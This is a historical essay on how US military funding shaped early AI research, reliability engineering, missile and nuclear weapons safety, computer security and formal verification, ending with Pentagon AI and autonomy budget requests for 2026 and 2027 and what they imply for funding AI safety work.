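AI research began with private money. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to give $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories took part at their employers' expense. But IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report around 1960 argued against broad support for the field. The Air Force was already paying for most of the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. At MIT, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch from a military-funded laboratory in return for supervising some of its students.

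The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) made AI a much larger field. In 1962 it opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work together. Licklider gave long grants to a few universities and left the researchers mostly alone. The largest project, at MIT, was officially about military command and control, but Licklider mainly wanted it to develop a way for many people to use one computer at the same time. About a third of its $2.3 million a year went to AI. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, later said that nothing like this support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

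These were small sums by military standards. Licklider's old office spent $15 million on all kinds of computing research in 1965, and SAGE had cost hundreds of times as much. The money had a large effect because few others were funding this work, and because professors could use it to train students for years at a time. This is probably the best historical reason to think that a modest defence programme could make a big difference to AI safety research.

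This freedom began to end in 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct or apparent military use. The law was short-lived, but it left officials more eager for quick results, and they moved much of the computing budget from basic research (budget category 6.1) to applied research (6.2). In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for the British government's research council, and DARPA cut its robotics funding soon afterwards.

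DARPA's work on speech shows how much it matters how a sponsor tests results. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year to develop programs that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Five years later one of them may have met the target, but nobody had agreed beforehand exactly how to run the tests, and DARPA ended the project while people were still arguing about whether it had worked. When it returned to speech in 1984, it settled the tests in advance and held yearly evaluations that attracted companies and universities from several countries. The best methods spread quickly and soon reached commercial products. According to the National Research Council, though, the tests may also have led researchers to try fewer approaches, which would fit the multitask model.

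### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Strategic Computing programme was DARPA's largest early attempt to build intelligent machines. It spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its money, so Roland and Shiman are fairly independent. They may have missed some things, because DARPA never gave them full access to its records.

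Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and the result would be a machine that could see, hear, speak and reason. Kahn's boss, Robert Cooper, had to sell the plan to Congress, which was worried about a big Japanese computing project. Cooper wanted something to show for the money, so he added three military projects: an Army vehicle that could drive itself across rough country, an assistant that would respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and software to help naval commanders manage a battle.

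The programme's money helped raise total federal spending on AI research from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share rose from 58% to 69%. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry. Private investors followed, and several new firms began selling expensive computers designed for AI software. Within a few years, cheaper workstations had destroyed that business. This is a clear case of public money attracting private investment, but it also shows that private money can be badly spent.

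The programme never produced its thinking machine. The plan depended heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They did well on narrow tasks, but nobody built a general version that could combine different kinds of reasoning. Computer vision also fell short, because researchers couldn't find a reliable way to turn millions of points of light into an understanding of the scene. DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

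Poor management made things worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to organise the programme, none of which lasted long. Kahn wanted to follow whatever research looked promising, but Cooper wanted researchers to deliver the promised applications on schedule, and they never settled on one plan. Congress then cut DARPA's budget in 1986 and 1987.

Some parts of the programme did succeed. Speech recognition and language programs met or beat their goals, and the naval software went into use, as did computers with many processors working in parallel. Supporters say that DART, a program for planning military transport, saved enough money during the 1991 Gulf War to pay for all the programme's AI research, though such claims are hard to check. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would be misleading to call the programme a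 failure. The programme missed its main goal but left behind some useful technology and many trained researchers.

Missile orders made chips cheaper because engineers already knew how to make chips and mostly needed practice. Nobody in 1983 knew how to make a computer understand what it saw, and setting deadlines couldn't change that. Much of AI safety research is in a similar position today, so a big, hurried safety programme with yearly demonstrations could disappoint its sponsors in the same way. Funding research patiently, as Licklider did, looks like a better model.

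Safety was also a small part of Strategic Computing. Its four main goals were better AI and computers, transfer of research to the defence industry, more trained scientists, and better research facilities. Some computer scientists outside the plan objected because they worried about what would happen if the software ever controlled weapons. The Pentagon did pay for other work on whether software was correct.

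### Did military money bend research?

In his 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics*, the historian Paul Forman argued that military money drew American physicists in the 1950s towards instruments and techniques that the military could use, and away from trying to understand nature. Most of these physicists thought they were choosing their own problems, because military sponsors attached few conditions to their grants, but Forman thought they were fooling themselves. One of his main examples was the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser. Charles Townes had the idea for it in 1951 while in Washington for a Navy committee on short radio waves.

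Another historian, Daniel Kevles, objected that physics has no natural course for money to divert it from. He argued that physicists have always worked on what interested them and what somebody would pay for, and that they also helped decide what the military wanted. This is a good reply to the claim that the military corrupted physics, but it does less to answer the weaker claim that physicists would have done different work with different sponsors. Only the weaker claim matters for comparing capabilities and safety.

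David Noble's argument about machine tools in *Forces of Production* is more concrete because he could point to a rival technology. In the late 1940s, several companies were developing "record-playback" machines. A skilled machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated for every later part. The Air Force instead paid MIT to develop numerical control, in which engineers wrote out the movements as mathematical instructions. Numerical control suited the complicated curves of new aircraft, which machinists could not easily cut by hand. Manufacturers showed little interest in the expensive machines, so the Air Force bought more than 100 and had them installed at its contractors.

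Noble thought that managers also liked numerical control because it took power away from skilled workers. He argued that neglecting small workshops hurt American industry when Japanese firms later sold simpler, cheaper models. His critics can fairly answer that record-playback might never have handled difficult parts, and that cheap microprocessors eventually made numerical control practical for small workshops too. So the Air Force probably steered the development of machine tools for perhaps twenty years, until commercial customers became important enough to redirect it.

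AI researchers had similar complaints. Some later called the 1980s "years of distraction" because Strategic Computing's demonstrations had tied them to very specific promises.

### When the military became a small customer

Commercial customers overtook the government as buyers of chips within a decade. Mowery reports that the government's share of shipments fell from 100% in 1962 to 10% in 1978. In 1977 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, and his deputy for research, William Perry, responded to this shift by starting to plan precise weapons that used electronics from the commercial market. They hoped these weapons would make up for the Soviet Union's larger numbers of tanks and soldiers.

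The US armed forces took so long to design, test and buy a new system that its electronics were already old by the time they bought it. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) describes how the Pentagon tried to develop its own military chips in the 1980s, just as commercial ones were starting to pull ahead. The programme, called Very High Speed Integrated Circuits, cost more than $900 million, and few of its chips ended up in weapons.

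DARPA's Very Large Scale Integration programme, which had a similar name, did much better. From 1978 it paid universities to find new ways of designing chips and computers, let them publish everything and didn't insist on a direct military use. It also ran a service that turned researchers' designs into working chips within ten weeks. By 1989 people at more than 360 institutions had used the service. Sun Microsystems, which sold powerful desktop computers, grew out of a project that the programme funded at Stanford, and universities spending DARPA money accounted for 80% of Sun's first-year sales. Military sponsors seem to get more from research when they are less specific about what they want. The two programmes had different aims, so comparing them isn't a fair experiment, but the comparison fits what Howell and colleagues found about Air Force awards.

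Defence research could also improve chipmaking long after defence sales had shrunk. In 1973 the optics company Perkin-Elmer used techniques from spy satellites to build a machine that projected patterns onto silicon, which made chip factories far more productive. Today's machines for making advanced AI chips are its distant descendants.

The Pentagon now accounts for less than 1% of the chip market, according to American Affairs, and about two-thirds of its chip spending goes on designs decades behind the best. In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Cohen, Leheny and colleagues contrast this with the 1960s and 1970s, when the military could steer the technology by paying premium prices. Under the learning rule, chip prices would be less than half a percent higher if a customer that had always bought 1% of all chips had never existed.

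The market for frontier models is much more like today's chip market than that of 1962, so military orders probably add little to the general capabilities of the best models. They matter more for specialized versions that civilians don't want, just as the Pentagon still has its own suppliers for some signal-processing chips. American Affairs argues that the US military must again be the first to use the most advanced chips. It could do that by buying faster, without much affecting what companies invent.

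Buying commercial products also makes it harder to finish safety work in time. The Air Force could study SAGE's computers for years because their design hardly changed. If a defence ministry takes two years to test a language model, the supplier will have replaced that model by the time the results are ready.

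## How the armed forces came to pay for reliability and safety

The US armed forces began paying for reliability because so much of their electronic equipment didn't work. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a book sponsored by the Air Force, reports that about 70% of the Navy's electronics weren't operating properly in 1949. During the Second World War, up to 60% of the airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and the electronics on bombers barely ran for 20 hours without trouble.

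Most radios and radar sets of the time used vacuum tubes, which controlled electric currents and burned out like light bulbs. In one survey, repair crews replaced about 180,000 tubes in a year in 4,000 pieces of equipment, an average of about 45 each. Radar sets were malfunctioning 84% of the time. The cost of a bomber's electronics rose from about $5,000 before the war to as much as $750,000 on the jets of the mid-1950s. The military was also spending more on maintaining its electronics than on designing and building them. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* describes the unreliable tube as the catalyst for the new discipline.

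The Pentagon formed a study group in December 1950 and replaced it in 1952 with a permanent one, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). Researchers began collecting discarded tubes from military bases and factories to find out why they had failed. Cornell University received about 100,000 of them, and roughly 30% of those it tested had no defect under the military's specifications. Repair crews were throwing away good tubes, so better tubes alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

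### Mean time between failures

Engineers needed a number that a contract could specify. The usual one is the mean time between failures, which Henney and colleagues define as:

*θ* = *Mt*/*f*

*M* is the number of machines on test, *t* is how long each one runs, and *f* is the total number of failures. If ten radars run for 100 hours each and fail 50 times between them, their mean time between failures is 20 hours.

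In a large system, small failure rates add up quickly. By 1953 the aiming equipment for anti-aircraft guns used 500 tubes. Suppose each tube fails on average once in 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of constant use. With 500 tubes, one will fail every 20 hours on average. If failures come at a steady rate and any one of them stops the equipment, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *θ* is the mean time between failures and *e* is about 2.72. For an eight-hour watch that is 67%. Raising it to 95% requires a mean time between failures of 156 hours, so each tube must last 78,000 hours on average, or almost nine years.

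A cheaper solution is to carry a spare. Two complete sets, each with a 67% chance of lasting the watch, give the crew an 89% chance that at least one will. But this works only if the sets fail independently. Two copies of a target recogniser that has learned to look for trenches will make the same mistake at the same moment. This is one reason these methods work poorly for AI.

AGREE's final report, in 1957, recommended that the services set minimum reliability figures for new equipment and make manufacturers prove by testing that they had met them. In the multitask model, buyers get too little of whatever they can't measure, and AGREE had made reliability measurable. The electronics company RCA (1969) claimed credit for the first such test. By 1964, the Air Force had written reliability into its regulations and equipment specifications and had officers whose job was to check it (Allen, Barton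 and colleagues, *Handbook for Reliability and Maintainability Monitors*, 1964).

*Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* compares the wartime figure of 20 trouble-free hours with a later average of more than 950. But much of that improvement must have come from replacing tubes with transistors, and nobody can say how much would have happened without the new contract terms.

### Minuteman's parts

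The Minuteman missile needed even better parts. A bomber's electronics could go to a repair shop between flights, but Minuteman's guidance system had to run day and night in a silo so that the missile could launch at a moment's notice. The Air Force therefore paid for a programme in which the guidance contractor, Autonetics, traced failures to their causes and made its suppliers change how they manufactured the parts.

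One of those suppliers was Fairchild Semiconductor. *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), by the historian Christophe Lécuyer, describes how some of its transistors stopped working when someone tapped them, because loose specks of metal inside caused short circuits. Jean Hoerni, one of Fairchild's founders, solved this by leaving a protective layer of oxide on the silicon. Robert Noyce then based his integrated circuit on the same process. Hoerni had the idea before the tapping problem arose, but the problem gave Fairchild a strong reason to develop it.

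The Air Force wanted a transistor that didn't fail, and the solution helped make modern computing possible. Because work on reliability can also advance capabilities, spending on the two is harder to compare.

Civilians gained a lot from the military's reliability work. RCA reported that its prediction methods had become standard in industry as well as at the Pentagon. A maker of telephone equipment explained reliability prediction to its customers in the Lenkurt Demodulator (1964). The Reliability Analysis Center's *Reliability Design Handbook* describes a Pentagon information centre that collected failure data on electronic parts for military, space and commercial users. Airlines and telephone companies also wanted to avoid breakdowns, so they would probably have developed similar methods eventually. Aeronautical Radio, a company owned by airlines, did one of the main studies of failed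 tubes. The military contributed by paying for the work early and then sharing the data.

### From missile accidents to system safety

A system can be reliable and still be dangerous. In December 1960 an elevator at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was lowering a fuelled Titan missile into its silo after a test when the elevator gave way and the missile exploded. According to an Air Force account that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has often retold, the designers had planned for raising a fuelled missile to fire it but hadn't thought about lowering one.

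Aircraft makers traditionally improved safety by flying a plane, fixing whatever went wrong and flying it again. This method was badly suited to missiles, because one accident could destroy a whole launch site. System safety means looking for hazards in the whole system, including its operators and procedures, before anything goes wrong. The Air Force's ballistic missile division issued its first system safety requirements for contractors in 1962, and Minuteman was the first weapon to have a formal system safety programme. Four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos in 1963 and 1964, and in 1965 a fire in a Titan silo in Arkansas killed 53 civilian workers. In 1969 the Pentagon issued a single system safety standard for all its services, MIL-STD-882.

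The standard has changed several times, but its main idea is to rank each hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already used both measures. The table below comes from the fifth revision, the department's *System Safety* (2012).

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
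| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and "negligible" if it would cost less than $100,000 and nobody would miss a day's work. "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million.

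Suppose a wiring fault could fire a drone's missile while the ground crew is loading it. Someone could die, so the hazard is catastrophic. If the fault is unlikely but possible during the drone's life, its probability is remote and the risk is serious. A switch that makes the accident improbable would lower the risk to medium. The best solution is to design the launcher so that it has no power during loading, which removes the hazard.

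The standard lists possible fixes in order of preference. Engineers should eliminate the hazard if they can, then try changing the design, adding a safety device, or installing an alarm. Warning signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. A programme cannot classify a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training. Before anyone can accept a high or serious risk, a representative of the system's future users must agree.

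All of this has to happen within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a determined commander can still accept a high risk. The standard mainly ensures that someone accepts the risk in writing.

Applying the table to AI raises two problems. The most severe category starts at a single death, so an error that kills one person ranks the same as one that kills a thousand. A programme can get approval to adapt the categories, but someone has to think of doing so. Probabilities are also hard to estimate for software, because a new program has no history of failures. The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has over the hazard, and requires more thorough testing and analysis as that control increases. This is sensible for ordinary code, which engineers can read line by line, but nobody yet knows which analysis would be thorough enough for a neural network.

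### Whom the standard protects

In the foreword to its *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the Department of Defense promised to protect "private and public personnel" and public property from accidents. The 2012 foreword mentions only "personnel", although analysts still have to consider hazards to the public.

Harm to civilians in combat was added to the safety standard much later. In August 2022 the defence secretary approved a plan for reducing such harm, which included amending the standard and suggested features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the resulting change, issued in September 2023, which added civilian harm to the definitions and to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify. The Pentagon had used the standard for 54 years by then. It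 had other rules on civilian casualties during that time, including the law of war, but safety engineers designing a weapon had little reason to treat mistaking a bus for a target as a hazard.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, thought that military organisations and autocratic governments consider risks to society but give too little weight to risks to individuals. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses Starr's work to argue that AI firms are now weakening these older standards.

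The Pentagon isn't satisfied with MIL-STD-882. A working group considered 31 standards from outside the government and found only one that might replace it, but rejected that one partly because its wording wasn't contractually binding. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that engineers had found 62 gaps in the military standard, and that the group was still considering whether to revise or replace it.

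Civilians gained mostly from the methods. In the early 1960s Bell Laboratories invented fault trees to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. To draw one, engineers start with the accident and work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. Suppose a launch requires both a false signal, with a chance of one in 1,000, and a stuck switch, with a chance of one in 500. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 500,000. If dampness could cause both, the risk is much higher, and drawing the tree helps engineers notice such shared causes. Civilian nuclear engineers adopted the method for reactors in the 1970s.

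### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. Leaders want them always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise. Each extra lock makes an unauthorised explosion less likely but gives the weapon another way to fail in war. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma and argues that military organisations tend to care more about "always" and civilian leaders more about "never".

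Reliability, the "always" requirement, came first. The material in the early bombs was so precious that designers wanted no more than two failures in 100,000 uses, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). (Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.) The designers had to meet this goal partly with ordinary components, including clock timers from kitchen ovens, so they installed many parts in duplicate. By the early 1950s the country was making enough material for a large stockpile, and a committee relaxed the goal to one failure in 100.

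Designers next considered the bomber's crew, since an early explosion could destroy the plane. They turned only afterwards to accidents that might set off a weapon before it was dropped. Stevens spent three decades in the programme, and his account closely matches what economic theory predicts about whom an army protects first.

A typical bomb has a plutonium core surrounded by high explosive. Detonators normally fire at several points at once, so that the blast squeezes the core evenly and starts a nuclear reaction. In a crash or a fire, the explosive would probably go off at one point first. A weapon is one-point safe if such an accident almost certainly won't produce a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon required that, if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Another rule, covering faulty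 components, limited accidental nuclear explosions to one per billion weapon lifetimes in normal conditions and one per million accidents.

### Coded locks

Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, were a response to a different fear, that someone might use American nuclear weapons without permission. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found that the United States had very little physical control over some of its nuclear weapons there. At one base, a single young American soldier with a rifle was guarding bombs already loaded on German aircraft. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

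Two years is fast by the standards of nuclear safety. It helped that engineers already had a workable idea, but politics probably mattered more, because the locks protected the American government's control over when a nuclear war would start. The locks took much longer to reach weapons that seemed to be in safe hands. In 1990 submarine crews needed an order from outside before launching a missile, but they could still physically launch one without an outside code.

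### Palomares and Thule

During the 1960s the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a Soviet attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

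In January 1966 a bomber collided with a refuelling aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. The Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. Two years later, a bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and the high explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, so one-point safety apparently worked.

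The political scientist Scott Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the Thule bomber was a kind of safety measure. Its crew was watching an early-warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could find out whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If the bomber had crashed on the base and caused a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked very much like an attack.

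Sagan uses cases like this to compare two theories. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if they have backup systems, strict training and a habit of learning from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Backups can make things worse by adding complexity, and people often hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. Sagan found so many close calls that he considered Perrow's theory the better guide. No American nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, but Sagan argues that the close calls show how much luck was involved, which seems right for Goldsboro at least.

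The government stopped the airborne alert in 1968, after Thule. The new numerical limits followed within weeks, and Sandia set up a group to design safer weapons that year. According to Sandia Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, in 1970 engineers began studying how existing weapons would behave in an accident. They later gave priority to bombs on aircraft, because of past crashes and trouble with the switches that armed the bombs.

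### From invention to installation

Sandia had a good solution by 1972. It put the parts that set off a weapon behind a barrier with two "strong links", which are switches that an accident is very unlikely to close. One closes only after the operator gives a specific code, and the other only after the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance of both failing in an accident is less than one in a million, which meets the 1968 limit. The design also included a "weak link", a part that breaks early in a fire and without which the weapon can't explode.

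The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, describes the device as fairly simple and inexpensive. The device entered service in 1977, but by 1990, 18 years after its invention, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had it.

Insensitive high explosive spread even more slowly. A crash at about 100 miles per hour can set off conventional explosive, while the insensitive kind withstands about 1,200. It entered service in 1979, but by 1990 only 25% of the weapons had it. It prevents accidents like Palomares, where the main danger is to people who live nearby. The panel estimated that if the explosive in one bomb went off, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, and cleaning up would cost more than half a billion dollars.

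The SRAM-A missile is probably the worst example of delay. Engineers had warned since 1974 that a fire on a parked bomber might spread plutonium from the missile's warhead or cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept the missiles on bombers ready to take off at short notice until June 1990, when the defence secretary removed them after the concerns became public.

The Drell panel gave several reasons for such delays. Military requirements came first during the Cold War, and within a limited budget, new weapons had priority over repairs to old ones. Officials also put off changes to old weapons because they expected to replace them soon. Officers from the service that wanted the weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, which created a conflict of interest. Stevens describes an attitude among the engineers that a design deserved no extra credit for being safer than the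 agreed limit. This avoids wasting money but gives designers little reason to look for a safer design.

Submarine missiles show how much performance the Navy was unwilling to give up. In 1983 it chose conventional explosive for a new warhead on the Trident II, which could carry eight of them. With the insensitive kind, it would have had to accept one of these losses:

- about 10% of the missile's range
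- one of the eight warheads
- a modest part of each warhead's explosive power

The Navy also fuelled the motor in the middle of the ring of warheads with a rocket fuel that could detonate. A safer fuel in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The Navy argued that its bases were isolated and an accident there was very unlikely, which may well have been true. But the House Armed Services Committee panel thought that nobody had enough data to be sure, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on people who claimed that a weapon was safe.

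Better computers were one reason for the new doubts. Until the late 1980s, designers could simulate an accidental explosion in only two dimensions. When they began using three-dimensional calculations, they found that the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than they had believed. Advances in capability can therefore help safety research, sometimes by showing that earlier reassurances were wrong.

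By the mid-1990s most of the panel's concerns had gone away. A later study, also titled *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, attributes this in large part to the United States having retired many of its older weapons. The end of the Cold War may have improved nuclear safety as much as engineering did.

### Computers that can keep secrets

The military took computer security seriously before it suffered any famous disaster. In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and the armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machine. In 1967 the Pentagon asked a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out whether this was safe. The Ware report, finished in 1970, concluded that no existing system could reliably protect secrets from a hostile user who could write programs on it.

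This case fits the trust argument well. The military couldn't use a valuable new capability until it was secure, so it had a strong reason to pay for security.

The Air Force and others then funded attempts to build provably secure computers. A well-known result was the Bell–LaPadula model, which has two main rules. A program can't read information above its user's clearance, and it can't write information where people with a lower clearance could read it. The second rule stops a malicious program from copying a secret file into a public one.

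In 1983 the Pentagon published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It graded systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. Government experts tested products against it. At C2, a common commercial target, a computer had to identify each user and record what they did. At A1, the maker also had to give a mathematical proof that the design obeyed the security rules.

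Hardly anyone bought the best systems. Armed forces had said they wanted the most secure computers, but they mostly bought faster or cheaper ones. During the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, a big computer maker, developed a system that aimed for A1, but cancelled it in 1990 after sending it to customers for testing. The company doubted that it would sell enough copies, partly because of export limits. Evaluation could also take years, so a product was often out of date by the time it was graded.

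The Orange Book also reflected the military's concern with keeping secrets. Banks usually worry more about someone changing the records. In 1987 the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial systems therefore needed different rules. A military definition of security had become the main public one, even though many civilians wanted something else.

Civilians did eventually benefit. Commercial operating systems added better access controls and logs to earn the C2 security rating. In 2000 the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's code-breaking and computer security agency, released a free set of stricter access controls for the Linux operating system. Android phones have used them since 2013.

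### Proving that software works

A formal proof shows that a program obeys its specification in every case, given certain assumptions, while testing can only show that it works in the cases someone has tried. For example, engineers might prove that no message from a drone's camera can change a command to its motors. They have to state this requirement mathematically and then use software to check every step of the proof.

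The Pentagon and the National Security Agency were among the main sponsors of this work in the 1970s and 1980s, because they wanted A1 computers. Proofs were so laborious that for a long time they covered only designs or small programs. Civilian money mattered too, because chipmakers had their own strong reason to invest in proof after a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million in 1994. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian laboratory, proved that the code of seL4, a complete operating system kernel, matched its specification. A kernel is the core program that controls what all the others can do. seL4 had only about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years.

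DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012. Researchers had recently shown that they could break into an ordinary car's computers remotely, and military vehicles had similar weaknesses. The programme began with a small commercial drone, which a team of professional attackers easily took over. The programme's researchers then rewrote the drone's most important software, proved parts of it correct, and moved on to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

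They set out to prove only part of the helicopter's software correct. They divided its main computer into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart, so that a fault in one couldn't spread to the flight controls. In 2015 the attackers started with full control of one compartment, which ran ordinary camera software, and had about six weeks to break out of it. They could crash the software inside, but they couldn't reach anything else. They tried again later, during a flight, and also failed.

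This is strong evidence that proof can protect a real military vehicle from the kinds of attack its designers had in mind. It is less reassuring about AI. An army could prove that a target recogniser in a sealed compartment can never interfere with the flight controls, but it can't prove that the recogniser looks for tanks instead of trenches, because nobody knows how to write "looks like a tank" as a mathematical specification. DARPA has since funded programmes on machine learning itself.

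### The record

The table gives a rough lag for each case, from the first use of the capability to the first general standard or working safeguard.

| Work | What triggered the spending | Lag | Whom it protected first | What civilians gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic reliability | Constant breakdowns | 17 years (radar in 1940, AGREE report in 1957) | Crews and their missions | Methods, data and better chips |
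| System safety | Exploding missiles | 10 years (missiles on alert in 1959, common standard in 1969) | Missile crews and launch sites | Hazard analysis for reactors and other industries |
| Coded locks | Weak control of bombs in Europe | A few years | The government's own authority | Less risk of unauthorised use |
| Strong links | Bomber crashes | 32 years (1945 to 1977) | Everyone near a weapon | Less risk of an accidental explosion |
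| Computer security | Shared computers | About 20 years (early 1960s to 1983) | Military secrets | Access controls and logs |
| HACMS | Hacked vehicles | 11 years (Little Bird's first flights in 2004, test in 2015) | The vehicle and its mission | Published tools and proofs |

The exact lags depend on which dates one picks. Counting from the Ware report would cut the lag for computer security to 13 years, while counting until most weapons had strong links would make the lag for those much longer. The cases also leave out any dangers the military ignored, since it eventually paid in each one.

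Even so, the pattern fits the theory quite well. Military money did a lot to improve reliability and to address safety problems that threatened the military's own people, weapons or secrets. The military was slowest to pay for safety when outsiders would benefit most, as with insensitive explosive. Strong links are a partial exception, because the Air Force took decades to install them even though an accidental nuclear explosion on an air base would have been a disaster for the Air Force too.

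None of these histories gives totals for military spending on safety and on capabilities, so they can't show which grew faster. Safety usually arrived years after the capability was in service, and an obvious failure often prompted the funding. A recogniser that looks for trenches is a much less obvious failure than a dead tube or a burning silo, so the usual trigger for safety spending might come very late.

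## How much defence money reaches AI, and what it buys

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year and $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in 2027. Congress will probably provide only a small part of the 2027 request. Both figures include a lot of equipment that most people wouldn't call AI.

### The requests for 2026 and 2027

The 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Of the $13.4 billion requested, $9.4 billion (70%) was for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for uncrewed ships and boats, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026) also lists $1.2 billion for software and integration and only $200 million for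 AI and automation as such, about 1.5% of what its headline calls an AI budget. The $200 million figure is probably right, since it is roughly what remains after subtracting the other items from the total.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, with $1.15 trillion to come from the annual budget bill and $350 billion from reconciliation, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. (Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs.) The whole $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy was in the reconciliation part. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists four items:

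- $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, a plan to buy drones in large numbers, supply them, train people to use them and defend against enemy ones
- $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which includes government-owned computing centres and smaller ones in containers
- $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret
- $500 million for "pace-setting projects", such as using AI to help write intelligence reports and maintain equipment

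The infrastructure programme received no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. Most of the drone request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a little-known office that tests drones with American commandos. Its budget would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

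On 14 October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. He wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions, and called the money a one-time investment. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. But the Pentagon's overview puts all of the $53.6 billion in its reconciliation request, so the two are probably mostly the same money.

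### What Congress has done with them

Before defence money buys anything, the Pentagon requests it, Congress appropriates it, and the Pentagon obligates it by signing contracts. The Pentagon then pays the bills as they come in. Nearly all the large AI figures for 2027 are still requests. The later stages can be slow. Congress passed a reconciliation law with defence money in 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of that money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

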